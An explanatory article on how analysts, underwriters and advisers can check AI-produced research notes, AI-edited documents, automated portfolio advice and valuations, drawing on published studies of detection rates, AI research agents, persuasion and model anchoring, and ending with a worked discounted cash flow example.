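# Human verification of AI outputs in finance: research, valuations, documents and client objectives

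## What is being checked, and what would a working check look like?

Human verification of AI outputs means that a person checks something an AI system has produced, or material that AI may have made or altered, before anyone acts on it. In finance, it covers research notes, valuations, applicants' documents and investment advice. The checker is usually someone whose job already involved reading such material before AI was in use, such as an analyst, underwriter, auditor or adviser.

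Suppose three people in finance each receive something that looks fine but is wrong. An analyst at a fund manager opens a research note on a retailer, which the firm's language model drafted from company filings. It gives the operating margin as 8.4%. An underwriter, who decides whether a lender should accept an application, opens a bank statement that the applicant uploaded as a PDF. A financial adviser receives a proposed portfolio, mostly shares, for a 58-year-old client. Her firm's software built it from an online questionnaire, and she has to sign it before it goes out.

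### Honest error, deception and the wrong goal

The margin is an honest mistake. The model took the figure from the wrong year's column. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn of subtle errors like this, which come from "hallucination" (fluent but false statements by a model) and from other slips. The analyst can catch the error by opening the filing, which has the right number. Ordinary testing also works on honest mistakes, because nobody is adjusting them to get past the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups AI harms by the safeguards that work against them. According to the paper, standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk where there is no adversary, and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.

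The bank statement is a manipulated document, intended to deceive the underwriter. The applicant used an AI editing tool to put his own name on another person's genuine statement. Experience with past forgeries helps reviewers catch new ones less than experience with past mistakes helps them catch new mistakes, because a forger who learns what reviewers look for can remove it. The underwriter therefore needs evidence directly from the bank, where the applicant cannot alter it.

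The software correctly built a portfolio for someone who wants growth over fifteen years and can sit through a crash, but the client wants to help her daughter buy a flat in two years. She ticked "growth" because it sounded good, and the questionnaire had no question about the flat. Checking the portfolio for false information would find nothing, since every fund in it exists, and running the software again would give the same portfolio. The error is in the inferred objective, meaning the system's estimate of what the client wants, and the evidence against it is what the client knows about her own plans.

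These problems overlap. A lender's own AI can accurately summarise a forged statement, and an analyst gains little by tracing a figure to its source document if that document is fake. A client can also mislead the software unintentionally. An adviser or underwriter who suspects something is wrong often doesn't know which of these problems they are facing, and so doesn't know what evidence to look for.

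### Suitability, and two meanings of risk

Well before language models, regulators required advisers to give suitable advice, meaning advice that fits the client's goals, circumstances and ability to bear loss. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, wrote its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The guidelines define the suitability assessment as the whole process of collecting information about a client and then judging whether a given product suits that client. They also cover robo-advice, which is investment advice or portfolio management provided through an automated or semi-automated tool that clients use directly.

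Firms collect information on a client's risk tolerance and risk capacity, which are easy to confuse. Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss the client's finances can bear. ESMA puts tolerance under the client's objectives and ability to bear losses under the client's financial situation. The rulebook of the FCA, Britain's conduct regulator, makes the same division in *Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* (2024). The FCA's guidance on risk profiling defines "capacity for loss" as the customer's ability to absorb falls in the value of the investment. If any loss of capital would materially harm the customer's standard of living, the firm should take that into account in assessing the risk the customer is able to take.

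American usage differs by putting both facts under one name. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, uses "risk tolerance" in its guidance on the suitability rule for a customer's "ability and willingness" to risk losing some or all of the sum invested for the chance of a higher return. An adviser who sees "risk tolerance: moderate" on a screen can't tell whether it describes a cautious client with plenty of money or a bold one with very little, without knowing how the firm built the score. The client of 58 might truthfully say that a 30% fall wouldn't trouble her, even though it would mean her daughter lost the flat.

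### Looking at it, checking it against itself, asking someone else

The easiest check is to judge appearance, such as whether a note reads like the work of a competent analyst, whether the fonts on a statement are right, or whether a portfolio resembles others the firm has sold. AI has weakened this check more than any other, because fluent prose and correct layout are now so easy to produce. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI agents to change the names, addresses and identifying numbers on real financial PDFs while keeping each issuer's fonts and page layout. Three people with underwriting or loan-processing experience then reviewed the files without knowing that any were forged. They complained about how some pages looked, but none of those complaints matched an actual edit. The study is tiny, and the company behind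 it, Scam.ai, develops document-fraud detection products, but the result is what one would expect when an edit leaves the rest of the page unchanged.

A reviewer can also check whether an item is consistent with itself or with the other papers in the same file. The analyst can check whether the retailer's divisions add up to the reported total. The underwriter can add the credits to the opening balance, subtract the debits and compare the result with the closing balance, or check whether the account number in the summary matches the one in the transaction pages. The adviser can compare the client's answers with each other. ESMA says firms should notice contradictions such as little knowledge or experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, or a prudent risk profile combined with ambitious goals.

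A mismatch in these consistency checks is a reason to ask questions, but a match proves rather little, since a careful forger can use the same false number throughout, and a model that misread one figure can carry it through every later calculation. A mismatch may also have an innocent explanation. Ren and colleagues point out that honest applicants have several accounts, change address, and hold statements from issuers that mask account numbers in different ways. Resolving a mismatch therefore takes information from outside the file. ESMA tells firms that find a material inconsistency in a client's answers to contact the client and resolve it.

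The remaining option is to check against an outside source. For the research note, this is the filing, fetched from the regulator's or company's site rather than taken from the model's summary. For the bank statement, it is the bank, contacted through details found somewhere other than the statement, because the telephone number printed there may reach the forger. Independent confirmation is evidence from the issuer or another source, obtained through a channel that the presenter of the document does not control. It is the best evidence of provenance, meaning where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. For the portfolio, the source is the client. She is harder to use as a source than a bank, because people don't always know how they will feel about a loss until they have one. ESMA advises against asking clients whether they feel comfortable with risk, and suggests asking what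 level of loss they would accept over a given period.

Outside checks take the most time and try customers' patience the most, so a busy firm is most tempted to limit them.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

With any kind of check, each item falls into one of four cells. In the invented figures below, two reviewers, A and B, each check the same 100 items, 10 of which are wrong or forged.

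| | Item is wrong or forged (10) | Item is sound or genuine (90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Caught: A 3, B 9 | False alarm: A 1, B 7 |
| **Reviewer passes it** | Missed: A 7, B 1 | Correctly passed: A 89, B 83 |

The base rate is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks, here 10%. The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags, here 30% for A and 90% for B. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here about 1% for A and 8% for B.

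Accuracy is the share of all items that a reviewer gets right. A and B both score 92%, so accuracy gives a lender no reason to prefer either, although A passes seven bad files for every one that B passes. A reviewer who passes everything unread scores 90%, because when most items are sound, accuracy mainly reflects how many are sound. The rarer the errors, the higher that reviewer scores. However, seven of B's sixteen flags are false alarms, and each one delays a loan or takes an hour of somebody's time. Whether those false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much a missed item costs the lender, which accuracy doesn't measure.

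The two rates also separate skill from caution. A reviewer can raise the detection rate simply by flagging more, with no better idea of which items are bad. *Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out faint signals, treats these as two quantities, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI decision aids. One quantity is sensitivity, the ability to tell bad items from good. The other is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. The standard formula for sensitivity is

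d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. A scores about 1.8 and B about 2.7, so B isn't merely jumpier than A. B is better at telling the two sorts of item apart. Nobody could work that out from the detection rate alone.

Real studies often fill only part of the table. Ren and colleagues handed out only forged files, so their experiment leaves the right-hand column empty and cannot give a false-alarm rate. Its detection rate also depends on what counts as "caught". The reviewers marked 15 of 132 files Suspicious, a rate of 11.4%. But when the researchers compared the stated reasons with the genuine originals, they found that three of the 15 were based on details that also appeared in the originals, such as an empty account. Excluding those three lowers the rate to 9.1%. The reviewers marked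 two other files Insufficient information for reasons that traced back to the forgery, and including those raises it to 10.6%. The differences are small here, but a reviewer who is suspicious for the wrong reason will probably miss the next forgery.

### From a person in the loop to a control

Firms often describe human review as a control layer, meaning one of several safeguards in a process. That description is accurate only if the review stops errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call human oversight a "control and safety layer" and judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper offers a framework, not an experiment, and none of the four fields they tried it on (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) is financial, but the conditions they list apply easily to finance. The reviewer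 needs access to the relevant evidence, has to notice it and read it correctly, and then needs the authority and the means to act. An underwriter who isn't allowed to contact the bank lacks access to the evidence, however observant she is. An adviser may see that a portfolio is wrong but be unable to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

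*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on whether review catches errors as mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings and relied too heavily on their outputs in others. This failure is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking independently. Bengio and colleagues report that both forms appeared in fields such as aviation long before current AI. The analyst who copies the wrong 8.4% margin into her own model is an example of the first form, and an underwriter who skims a statement because the fraud software raised no alert is an example of the second. Causes include the effort of checking and a belief that the machine's judgment is better.

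A review with a decent detection rate adds nothing if other safeguards would have caught the same errors. Suppose a lender's software already flags every mismatched account number, and those are the only errors the underwriter catches. Her record looks good, but the lender would catch just as many errors without her. Her detection rate matters only for errors that the other safeguards miss, which are likely to be the harder ones, and a firm can measure that rate only by looking at those errors separately.

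A check also has to work at high volume, on the four-hundredth file of the month as well as on ten files in a quiet morning. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical reading. In the loan-document study, Ren and colleagues advertised the job as one to three hours' work for a package of 42 to 47 files, so even at the top of that range a reviewer had about four minutes a file. That is enough time to read a bank statement but not to get an answer from the bank. Nobody recorded how long the reviewers actually took.

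A firm also can't calculate its detection rate from its records. The log shows what reviewers flagged, and follow-up separates those flags into real errors and false alarms. Missed errors stay among the items that passed review until a borrower defaults or a client complains, and some are never discovered. To estimate the rate, a firm can slip items with known faults into the ordinary workload and count how many of them reviewers flag. Bengio and colleagues mention a version of this, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI.

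## Can professionals separate sound research from AI-generated noise?

AI-generated noise is machine-written research that reads well but adds no reliable information. An analyst deciding whether to rely on a research note can ask whether a machine wrote it, whether it is accurate, and whether it tells investors anything new. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Machine-written notes can be accurate, and notes written by either machines or people can be false or repeat facts that everyone who follows the company has already read. Knowing that a machine wrote a note therefore isn't enough to call it noise.

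The most direct test would be to give analysts a mixture of sound and faulty notes and record which ones they flag. Finance research has mostly studied the question indirectly, by measuring how markets react to AI-assisted articles, how AI reports score against professionals' reports, and whether AI text changes readers' minds. As a result, there is no good figure for how often analysts catch a faulty note.

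### What an AI-text detector can establish

Tools such as GPTZero and Originality.ai estimate from a text's style whether software wrote it. One clue is low "burstiness", meaning that the sentences vary less than a human writer's usually do. When machine-written text is rare, many of the articles that even a good detector flags can be human-written. For example, a hypothetical detector might flag 90% of machine-written articles and 1% of human-written ones. If machines wrote 13% of the articles on a site, about one in fourteen flagged articles would be human-written. If machines wrote only 1%, about half the flagged articles would be.

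Even when a detector correctly flags AI text in an article, readers learn little about whether the article is accurate. The detector may flag an analyst who does all the work herself and asks a model to tidy her English, and it will pass a promoter who makes up a company's sales figures in his own words. A fund manager can reasonably use a detector to enforce a rule about who writes the firm's research, or to estimate how much machine text a website carries, but someone still has to check the operating margin against the filing.

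### The Seeking Alpha ban

Investors publish their own articles about shares on Seeking Alpha, a website with roughly 20 million users. Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou studied about 76,000 of these articles, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises their findings. After ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the proportion of AI-assisted articles rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5%. It fell steeply after the site declared AI use equivalent to plagiarism in 2023 and enforced a ban. The researchers could therefore compare the same site before, during and after the surge in AI text.

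They measured AI use with Originality.ai and GPTZero. The low starting figure suggests the detectors rarely flagged human writing on this site. The fall after the ban is harder to interpret, because some authors may have hidden their AI use instead of stopping.

Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, until the ban reversed the trend. Their AI-assisted articles moved share prices and trading volume less than human articles did, drew fewer comments, and were less likely to become Editor's Picks. Other news on the same day could distort these comparisons, so the researchers also looked at trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Volume rose 15.6% for human articles and 8.0% for AI-assisted ones. Among contributors using AI, those with at least 18 months on the site got a stronger reaction to their articles than those who joined just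 after ChatGPT's launch, presumably because experienced contributors know which parts of a draft to discard.

Trading volume is an imperfect measure of information, because readers may ignore a good article that they don't trust. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that the sentiment of AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha predicted later returns. This is compatible with the weak reaction that Bradshaw and his co-authors found, because they measured what investors did within minutes rather than whether posts turned out to be right. Readers may have dismissed some posts too quickly. Hirshleifer and colleagues also saw signs of distorted beliefs on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for retail traders, where AI use followed surges of buying. A reader who knows only that AI helped write a post can't tell which of these patterns it fits.

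AI also made it easier to write about neglected companies. At the peak of AI use, the share of firms with coverage on Seeking Alpha rose from roughly 40% to 47%. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, this wider coverage raised liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price, by 5% to 6%. An ordinary note on a neglected company can be more useful to investors than a polished note on Apple that repeats existing research.

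### One result, four theories

Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov showed how much easier AI has made it to write finance papers. They searched company accounts for signals that might predict which shares will do well and found more than 30,000 candidates, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. A search that wide produces many flukes. If none of the 30,000 had predictive power, an ordinary 5% significance test would still pass about 1,500 of them. Novy-Marx and Velikov ran further tests, compared the candidates with 200 published anomalies, and kept 95 of the signals.

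They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 name each signal and write four papers about it, each with a different hypothesis and theoretical justification. It produced 380 papers, with introductions and citations, in about 12 hours. A referee who spent an hour on each paper would need more than nine working weeks to read them all.

The statistics behind the papers came from the researchers' own tests, so a referee who checked the tables might find nothing wrong. The explanations are the weak part, because the model wrote four accounts of the same pattern after the pattern was known, a practice called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". These explanations shouldn't make a reader more confident that the pattern will last, as a convincing explanation usually does, because the model could produce three more for the same data. A reader who saw only one of the four papers would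 have no way to know about the other explanations.

Penn State describes the papers as nearly indistinguishable from human work, but reports no trial in which referees tried to tell them apart. The scale of production is much better supported than the claim that experts can't spot the papers.

### AI reports against professionals' reports

The most detailed comparison of the quality of AI research on individual companies comes from a team at JPMorganChase. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four "deep research agents", products that plan a search, read web pages and write a long report with citations. The agents came from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Perplexity, and ran on 2025 models, so current products may do better.

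The team chose 25 large American companies in technology, finance and health care, and collected 100 professional reports on them from two research firms, called A and B. The reports covered two quarters and came out shortly before the companies announced their results. For each one, the agents wrote a report on the same company and quarter. The prompts included a detailed outline of what the research firm's reports contain, because this made the agents' reports more complete.

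The researchers then scored three things. One was the quality of the analysis, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), averaged over comprehensiveness, coherence, depth and the quality of the assumptions. Another was the accuracy of the numbers: financial forecasts, target prices for the shares, and buy or sell recommendations. The last was whether the sources that a report cited supported its claims. For the financial forecasts, they used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

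SMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |A − F| / ((|A| + |F|) / 2)

Here A is the actual figure, F the forecast and n the number of companies. If the forecast is 90 and the actual figure is 110, the error is 20%. The table gives the results for reports in Firm A's format.

| | Firm A | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of analysis (1 to 4) | 2.84 | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
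| Error in financial forecasts | 17.1% | 21.5% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| Error in target price, six months on | 30.2% | 27.4% | 28.0% | 49.3% | 19.1% |
| Average bias in target price, six months on | +3.6% | +4.3% | +8.4% | +25.1% | +11.0% |
| Share price at or past target after six months | 40.0% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| Buy or sell call right after six months | 53.3% | 76.9% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 71.8% |
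| Claims that the cited source supports | not comparable | 86.0% | 69.6% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| Claims missing from the cited source | not comparable | 11.2% | 17.3% | 34.1% | 18.5% |

Professionals lead most clearly in the quality of analysis, especially depth, where Firm A scored 3.73 and the best agent, Gemini, scored 3.00. On assumptions, Gemini was slightly ahead, 2.00 to 1.91. Firm B's professionals also beat every agent overall, but narrowly, scoring 1.96 to Gemini's 1.78 in the same format. The gap between the two firms' scores is larger than the gap between Firm A and the best agent, so whether an agent is "as good as a professional" depends heavily on which professional it is compared with.

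Firm A forecast revenue and profit much better than the agents. Its error on operating income was 5.3%, compared with 16.8% for the best agent. It did badly on free cash flow, the cash left after a company's running costs and investment, with an error of 51.9% against Gemini's 9.5%. That brings its overall score close to Grok's. A plain average of the six forecast items would put Grok ahead, with an error of about 17.1% against Firm A's 18.3%, so the overall ranking depends on how the items are weighted.

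The target prices give professionals no clear advantage. After six months, Perplexity's targets were more accurate than Firm A's but less accurate than Firm B's, which had an error of 12.9%. In the table, every group set its targets too high on average. The recommendation scores are hard to trust as a ranking because Haque and colleagues report two different results for OpenAI's agent after three months. It got the direction right 63.3% of the time in their main results and 80.0% in an appendix comparison that uses the same report format.

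The agents may also have had an advantage. The researchers generated the AI reports after the professional ones, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. They told the agents to use only information from before the professional report's date, and nearly all the sources the agents cited were from before that date. But an agent could have read a later figure without citing it.

### Where the AI reports fell short

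The agents included nearly every section the prompt asked for, but the sections themselves had gaps that a reader judging by the headings would have missed. The professional report on Apple forecast how many iPhones the company would sell, while the agents mostly gave company-wide totals, as if one template fitted every business. Professionals also set out good and bad scenarios. One analyst valued a company's shares at $175 if antitrust action hurt its search business and $266 if its dominance lasted, while the corresponding AI report gave a single target of $210.

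Some AI reports also contradicted themselves. One assumed that revenue would grow 8% a year, but its table implied almost 10%. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research each section separately and never reconcile the sections.

The team counted a claim as a hallucination if it was missing from the cited source, whether or not it was true. One agent correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at about $35 billion, but linked to a press release that, as far as the Internet Archive shows, never existed. Another gave a share count for Amazon that other sources confirmed, but cited a page that didn't mention it. Both citations are worthless as evidence, but an analyst who concluded from them that the numbers were wrong would be mistaken. In reports of about 23 claims each, OpenAI's agent averaged between two and three claims that the cited source didn't contain.

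Human reports have errors too. The researchers had a model search the web to check the claims in Firm A's reports, which mostly lack citations. It found support for 76% of the claims, could not verify 19%, and marked just under 5% as wrong. Some of those apparent errors came from rounding or from sources that disagree. These rates can't be compared directly with the agents' rates because the methods differ too much.

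GPT-5 assigned the quality scores because grading one report by hand took an expert tens of hours. The team first compared GPT-5's grades with those of eight experts on a small set of reports, and the two agreed on 80% of pairwise comparisons. Agreement was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a different judge could have produced rather different results. The test used only AI-written reports, so it shows that GPT-5 can rank those roughly as experts do, but not that it scores human and AI reports on the same scale, which the main comparison requires. OpenAI's models also did both the grading and the claim checking for OpenAI's own agent, which came first for supported claims. That result may be right, but it would be more convincing with a judge from another company.

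### Experts who think little of the text but change their minds

*Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment using an older model, GPT-4, with eight finance students and five professionals who had more than five years in the industry. The participants read a neutral summary of an earnings call, in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts, and predicted whether the shares would rise or fall over three trading days. They then read an analysis that took a side, written by either a professional analyst or GPT-4, and could change their prediction. The researchers hid the companies' names so that participants could not draw on outside knowledge.

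Students changed their prediction after 31.3% of GPT-4's texts and 25.0% of the human analysts' texts. Professionals changed theirs less often after GPT-4's texts (24.7%) than after the analysts' (28.3%), and the three professionals with over ten years' experience changed theirs after 15.6% of GPT-4's texts. The professionals rated GPT-4's ordinary analyses 2.80 out of 5 for convincingness and the analysts' reports 3.48, while the students preferred GPT-4's writing.

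The professionals could tell the two kinds of text apart to some extent, but GPT-4 still changed their minds about a quarter of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to promote its view instead of just analysing, the share of texts that changed a professional's prediction more than doubled, from 13.6% to 31.8% for positive texts and from 16.7% to 36.4% for negative ones.

The professionals' predictions were right 61.3% of the time after they read the neutral summary and 44.7% after they also read the analysis, which is worse than a coin toss. These figures cover analyses by both GPT-4 and human analysts, so GPT-4 may not have caused the drop. The experiment was also small, with 75 cases that the researchers picked because the analysis changed a forecasting model's prediction. Randomly selected cases would probably have changed fewer minds. The analyses may have contained no false statements.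 GPT-4 argued for whichever side the researchers assigned it, and a reader could check every fact in such a text, find them all correct and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

Professionals also use AI to produce their own research, and may then have more material than they can check. In December 2023 the data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that searches its financial databases and makes charts in response to plain-language questions. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied 46,853 report-company pairs, drawn from reports that analysts at 21 brokerages wrote between January 2022 and October 2024. They compared changes in reports that cite FactSet after the launch with changes in other reports over the same period.

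Reports citing FactSet began to use 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods, and more of them appeared within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. The reports also had less effect on trading volume than before.

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For the others, the decline was mostly too small to detect. Xue and colleagues then gave a statistical model the same information the analysts had, and its forecasts didn't get worse after the launch. They conclude that the material was still informative but that busy analysts couldn't check and weigh all of it.

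The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury. A report that cites FactSet may have been written without AI, and one that doesn't may come from an analyst who used ChatGPT. The researchers also concede that their statistical model may have been trained on data from after the dates of its forecasts. But reports that cited rival data companies showed no similar change, which makes a general shift in how analysts work a less likely explanation. A manager who reviews such reports may miss a worse forecast, because the prose was no more repetitive or harder to read than before, and a longer source list and more charts may look like better research.

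### Checking a note claim by claim

To catch a misquoted filing, a reader has to check the note against the filing, because reading the note more attentively won't reveal the error. But a note contains too many claims to trace them all to their sources. A typical report in Haque and colleagues' test had about 23 claims, which would take about two hours to trace at five minutes each.

The analyst therefore starts from the conclusion and picks the claims that would change it if they were false. If the note on the retailer recommends buying because margins are recovering, the 8.4% operating margin matters a great deal and the number of shops probably doesn't. Choosing by the type of number is less reliable, because the agents got different types wrong. Environmental and governance ratings made up 31% of the numerical claims that OpenAI's agent misattributed, while for Grok and Perplexity the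 largest group was figures from financial statements, at just under a quarter.

She then opens the source for each of those claims instead of relying on the model's summary. If the link is dead or the page doesn't contain the claim, she treats the claim as unsupported and looks for the figure in the company's filing. The claim may still prove correct, as with the Synopsys acquisition. A working link isn't enough if the source is weak. Around 45% of the citations in the reports Grok wrote in Firm A's format were to sites that the researchers classed as low-trust, such as X and Seeking Alpha.

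With the source open, she checks the figure, the period and the unit. The retailer's 8.4% is in the filing, but for a different year, so searching the document for "8.4%" would seem to confirm it. One of the AI reports in Haque and colleagues' study dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024 and cited the regulator's page, which gives 3 November. A report can also give billions where its source gives millions. Sometimes two sources disagree. One of the professional reports put the drugstore chain CVS's 2023 operating income at $14.6 billion, while the company's release gives $13.7 billion. An analyst who finds a gap like that needs to know whether it is a mistake or an adjustment before she uses either figure.

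Next she recalculates any number that the note calculates from other numbers, such as a growth rate or a margin. This is quick compared with testing the valuation itself, and it caught the report whose 8% growth assumption didn't match its own revenue table.

None of these checks would catch a one-sided note in which every fact is true, like those GPT-4 wrote on request. To catch one, the analyst has to look for what the note leaves out. She can read the risk section of the filing and the transcript of the latest earnings call, search for the strongest case against the recommendation, and ask what would make the shares fall. For example, a note may correctly report that margins recovered, but its recommendation could still be wrong if they recovered only because the retailer cut its advertising for one quarter.

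Finally, she compares the note's forecasts with the consensus, the average of what other analysts expect. If they match, the note may be sound but probably adds nothing that the share price doesn't already reflect. Haque and colleagues observed that most of the AI analyses they examined combined arguments from other people's research. If the forecasts differ from the consensus, the note should contain a reason she can trace and check. Without a stated reason, a forecast far from the consensus is more likely to be an error than an insight.

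The procedure is based on the kinds of error researchers have documented, but none of them measured how many errors analysts catch when they use it. It also takes time, and the FactSet results suggest that the analysts who most need it have the least time for it.

### Why a second model isn't a neutral screener

A firm with too many notes to check might ask another model to screen them, but *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports, each of which states the analyst's bullish, neutral or bearish rating in its first sentence. They asked models, including GPT-5 and several small open ones, to read each report and give their own rating. The models saw each report in three versions: with the original first sentence, with that sentence deleted, and with a false rating in its place.

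GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time with the first sentence deleted and 94.6% with it in place. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since the rest of the report supports the analyst's view. The tests with false ratings are more revealing because the text that followed supported a different rating. GPT-5 still gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 48.8%. Coincidence can't explain GPT-5's result. If the first sentence had had no effect, GPT-5 would have disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of reports, so it couldn't have matched a false rating more often than that. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 11% to 60%, and larger models weren't reliably better.

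The analysts' influence did little harm to the models' accuracy, mainly because that accuracy was already low. Judged by how the shares later performed, the analysts' ratings were right about 33% of the time, as were those of most models that could see the analysts' ratings. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right about 40% of the time, because Hu and Zhao classed about 40% of the shares as neutral. The analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 reports bearish, so a model that follows their ratings will also lean bullish.

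Hu and Zhao asked for ratings rather than a search for errors, so their results apply only indirectly to screening. But a screening model that leans towards the first opinion it reads is least useful when that opinion is wrong. It may also give reviewers false confidence, because they may treat its agreement with the note as a second, independent view.

A firm can reduce the problem by removing the rating and the author's opinions before the model reads the note. When Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence that contained strongly subjective words, most of the open models became more accurate, typically by two to four percentage points. The firm can also give the model a narrower task, such as listing a note's claims beside the passages that are supposed to support them. This saves an analyst a lot of searching, but she still has to read the passages, because the second model may misread the same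 column of the filing as the first did.

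## How can an implausible valuation be caught?

An analyst can't trace every figure in a research note to a source, because some are forecasts. Suppose the note on the retailer values the business at $2.5 billion, assuming its cash flow will grow 5% a year over the next decade. She can't check that growth rate against a filing. Because a valuation depends heavily on such assumptions, she has to judge whether they are plausible, and to do that she needs to know how the price is calculated from them.

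### From future cash to a price today

The standard method is a discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF. It treats a company as worth the cash it will produce for its investors after paying its costs and taxes and making the investments it needs. Cash that arrives later counts for less, because investors could have earned a return in the meantime and because the cash may never arrive. The discount rate is the annual return that investors want for waiting and taking that risk. At 9%, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today (100 / 1.09), and $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24 (100 / 1.09¹⁰).

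Nobody can forecast every future year separately. An analyst typically forecasts five or ten years in detail and then assumes that cash flow grows at a constant rate for ever. If C is next year's cash flow, r the discount rate and g the growth rate, an endless series that starts next year is worth

V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is lower than r, the terms shrink and their sum is

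V = C / (r − g)

Suppose the retailer will produce $100 million next year and the discount rate is 9%. With 3% growth, the business is worth $100 million / (0.09 − 0.03), or about $1.67 billion. With 5% growth, it is worth $100 million / (0.09 − 0.05), or $2.5 billion. Changing one assumption by two percentage points raises the valuation by 50%. The arithmetic is correct both times, so a reviewer who recalculates every cell will find no error.

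This gets worse as the two rates get closer. Raising growth from 5% to 7% doubles the value to 5,000, and at 9% the formula stops working. In a full DCF, the formula gives only the value of the years after the detailed forecast, but that is often most of the total.

### Running the formula backwards

A reviewer can also work backwards from the valuation to the growth rate it implies, which helps when a note doesn't state its long-run growth rate. Rearranging the formula gives g = r − C/V, so a value of 2,500 implies growth of 9% − 100/2,500, or 5%. The reviewer can then ask whether any company can grow 5% a year for ever.

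If the economy grows 4% a year, including inflation, a company growing 5% doubles its share of the economy about every 72 years. It would eventually be bigger than the whole economy, which is impossible, but for a small company that point is centuries away, so the impossibility alone is weak evidence about today's price. The more immediate problem is that 47% of the 2,500 comes from cash that arrives more than 20 years from now. The price makes sense only if the retailer keeps growing faster than the economy for decades while competitors try to take its customers. Many analysts therefore cap long-run growth at the economy's growth rate.

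The increase from 1,667 to 2,500 also leaves out the cost of faster growth. If the retailer earns a profit of 133 and makes a 12% annual return on new investment, it has to reinvest a quarter of its profit to grow 3% a year, which leaves the 100 in the example. To grow 5%, it has to reinvest five-twelfths, which leaves about 78. The value is then 78 / 0.04, or roughly 1,940, which removes about two-thirds of the apparent gain.

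### Cheap tests first

Some mistakes take a minute to find and others take an afternoon, so it makes sense to run the quickest tests first. Suppose the note values the retailer's whole business at $2,500 million, subtracts $400 million of debt and divides by 200 million shares to get $10.50 a share. It recommends buying because the shares cost $8.75. The table lists the tests roughly from quickest to slowest.

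| Test | What the reviewer does | Mistakes it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Units and share count | Compares both with the latest filing | Thousands read as millions; an old share count |
| Date of the price | Looks up the current share price | A gain that has already happened; a missed share split |
| Real or nominal rates | Checks that growth and discount rate treat inflation the same way | Growth with inflation, discounted at a rate without it |
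| Debt counted once | Checks whether the cash flow is before or after interest | Debt forgotten, or subtracted twice |
| Implied multiple | Divides the value by cash flow and compares similar companies | Growth or discount rates far from what the market assumes |
| Implied growth and margin | Compares both with the company's own record | Forecasts the company has never come near |
| Sensitivity | Changes the two or three assumptions that matter most | A recommendation that depends on one guess |

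Small errors in the first two rows can matter as much as bad forecasts. If staff share options and convertible bonds will create another 20 million shares, each share is worth $9.55 instead of $10.50. If the price has risen from $8.75 to $10.20 since the model fetched it, the estimated gain has fallen from 20% to 3%.

Mixing real and nominal rates is a mistake that is harder to see. With inflation at 2%, a nominal discount rate of 9% corresponds to a real rate, which excludes inflation, of about 7%. If a spreadsheet uses the 7% with a nominal growth rate of 3%, the valuation is 100 / 0.04, or 2,500 again. A reviewer who sees only the 2,500 can't tell whether it comes from excessive growth or mismatched rates, so she has to check the rates.

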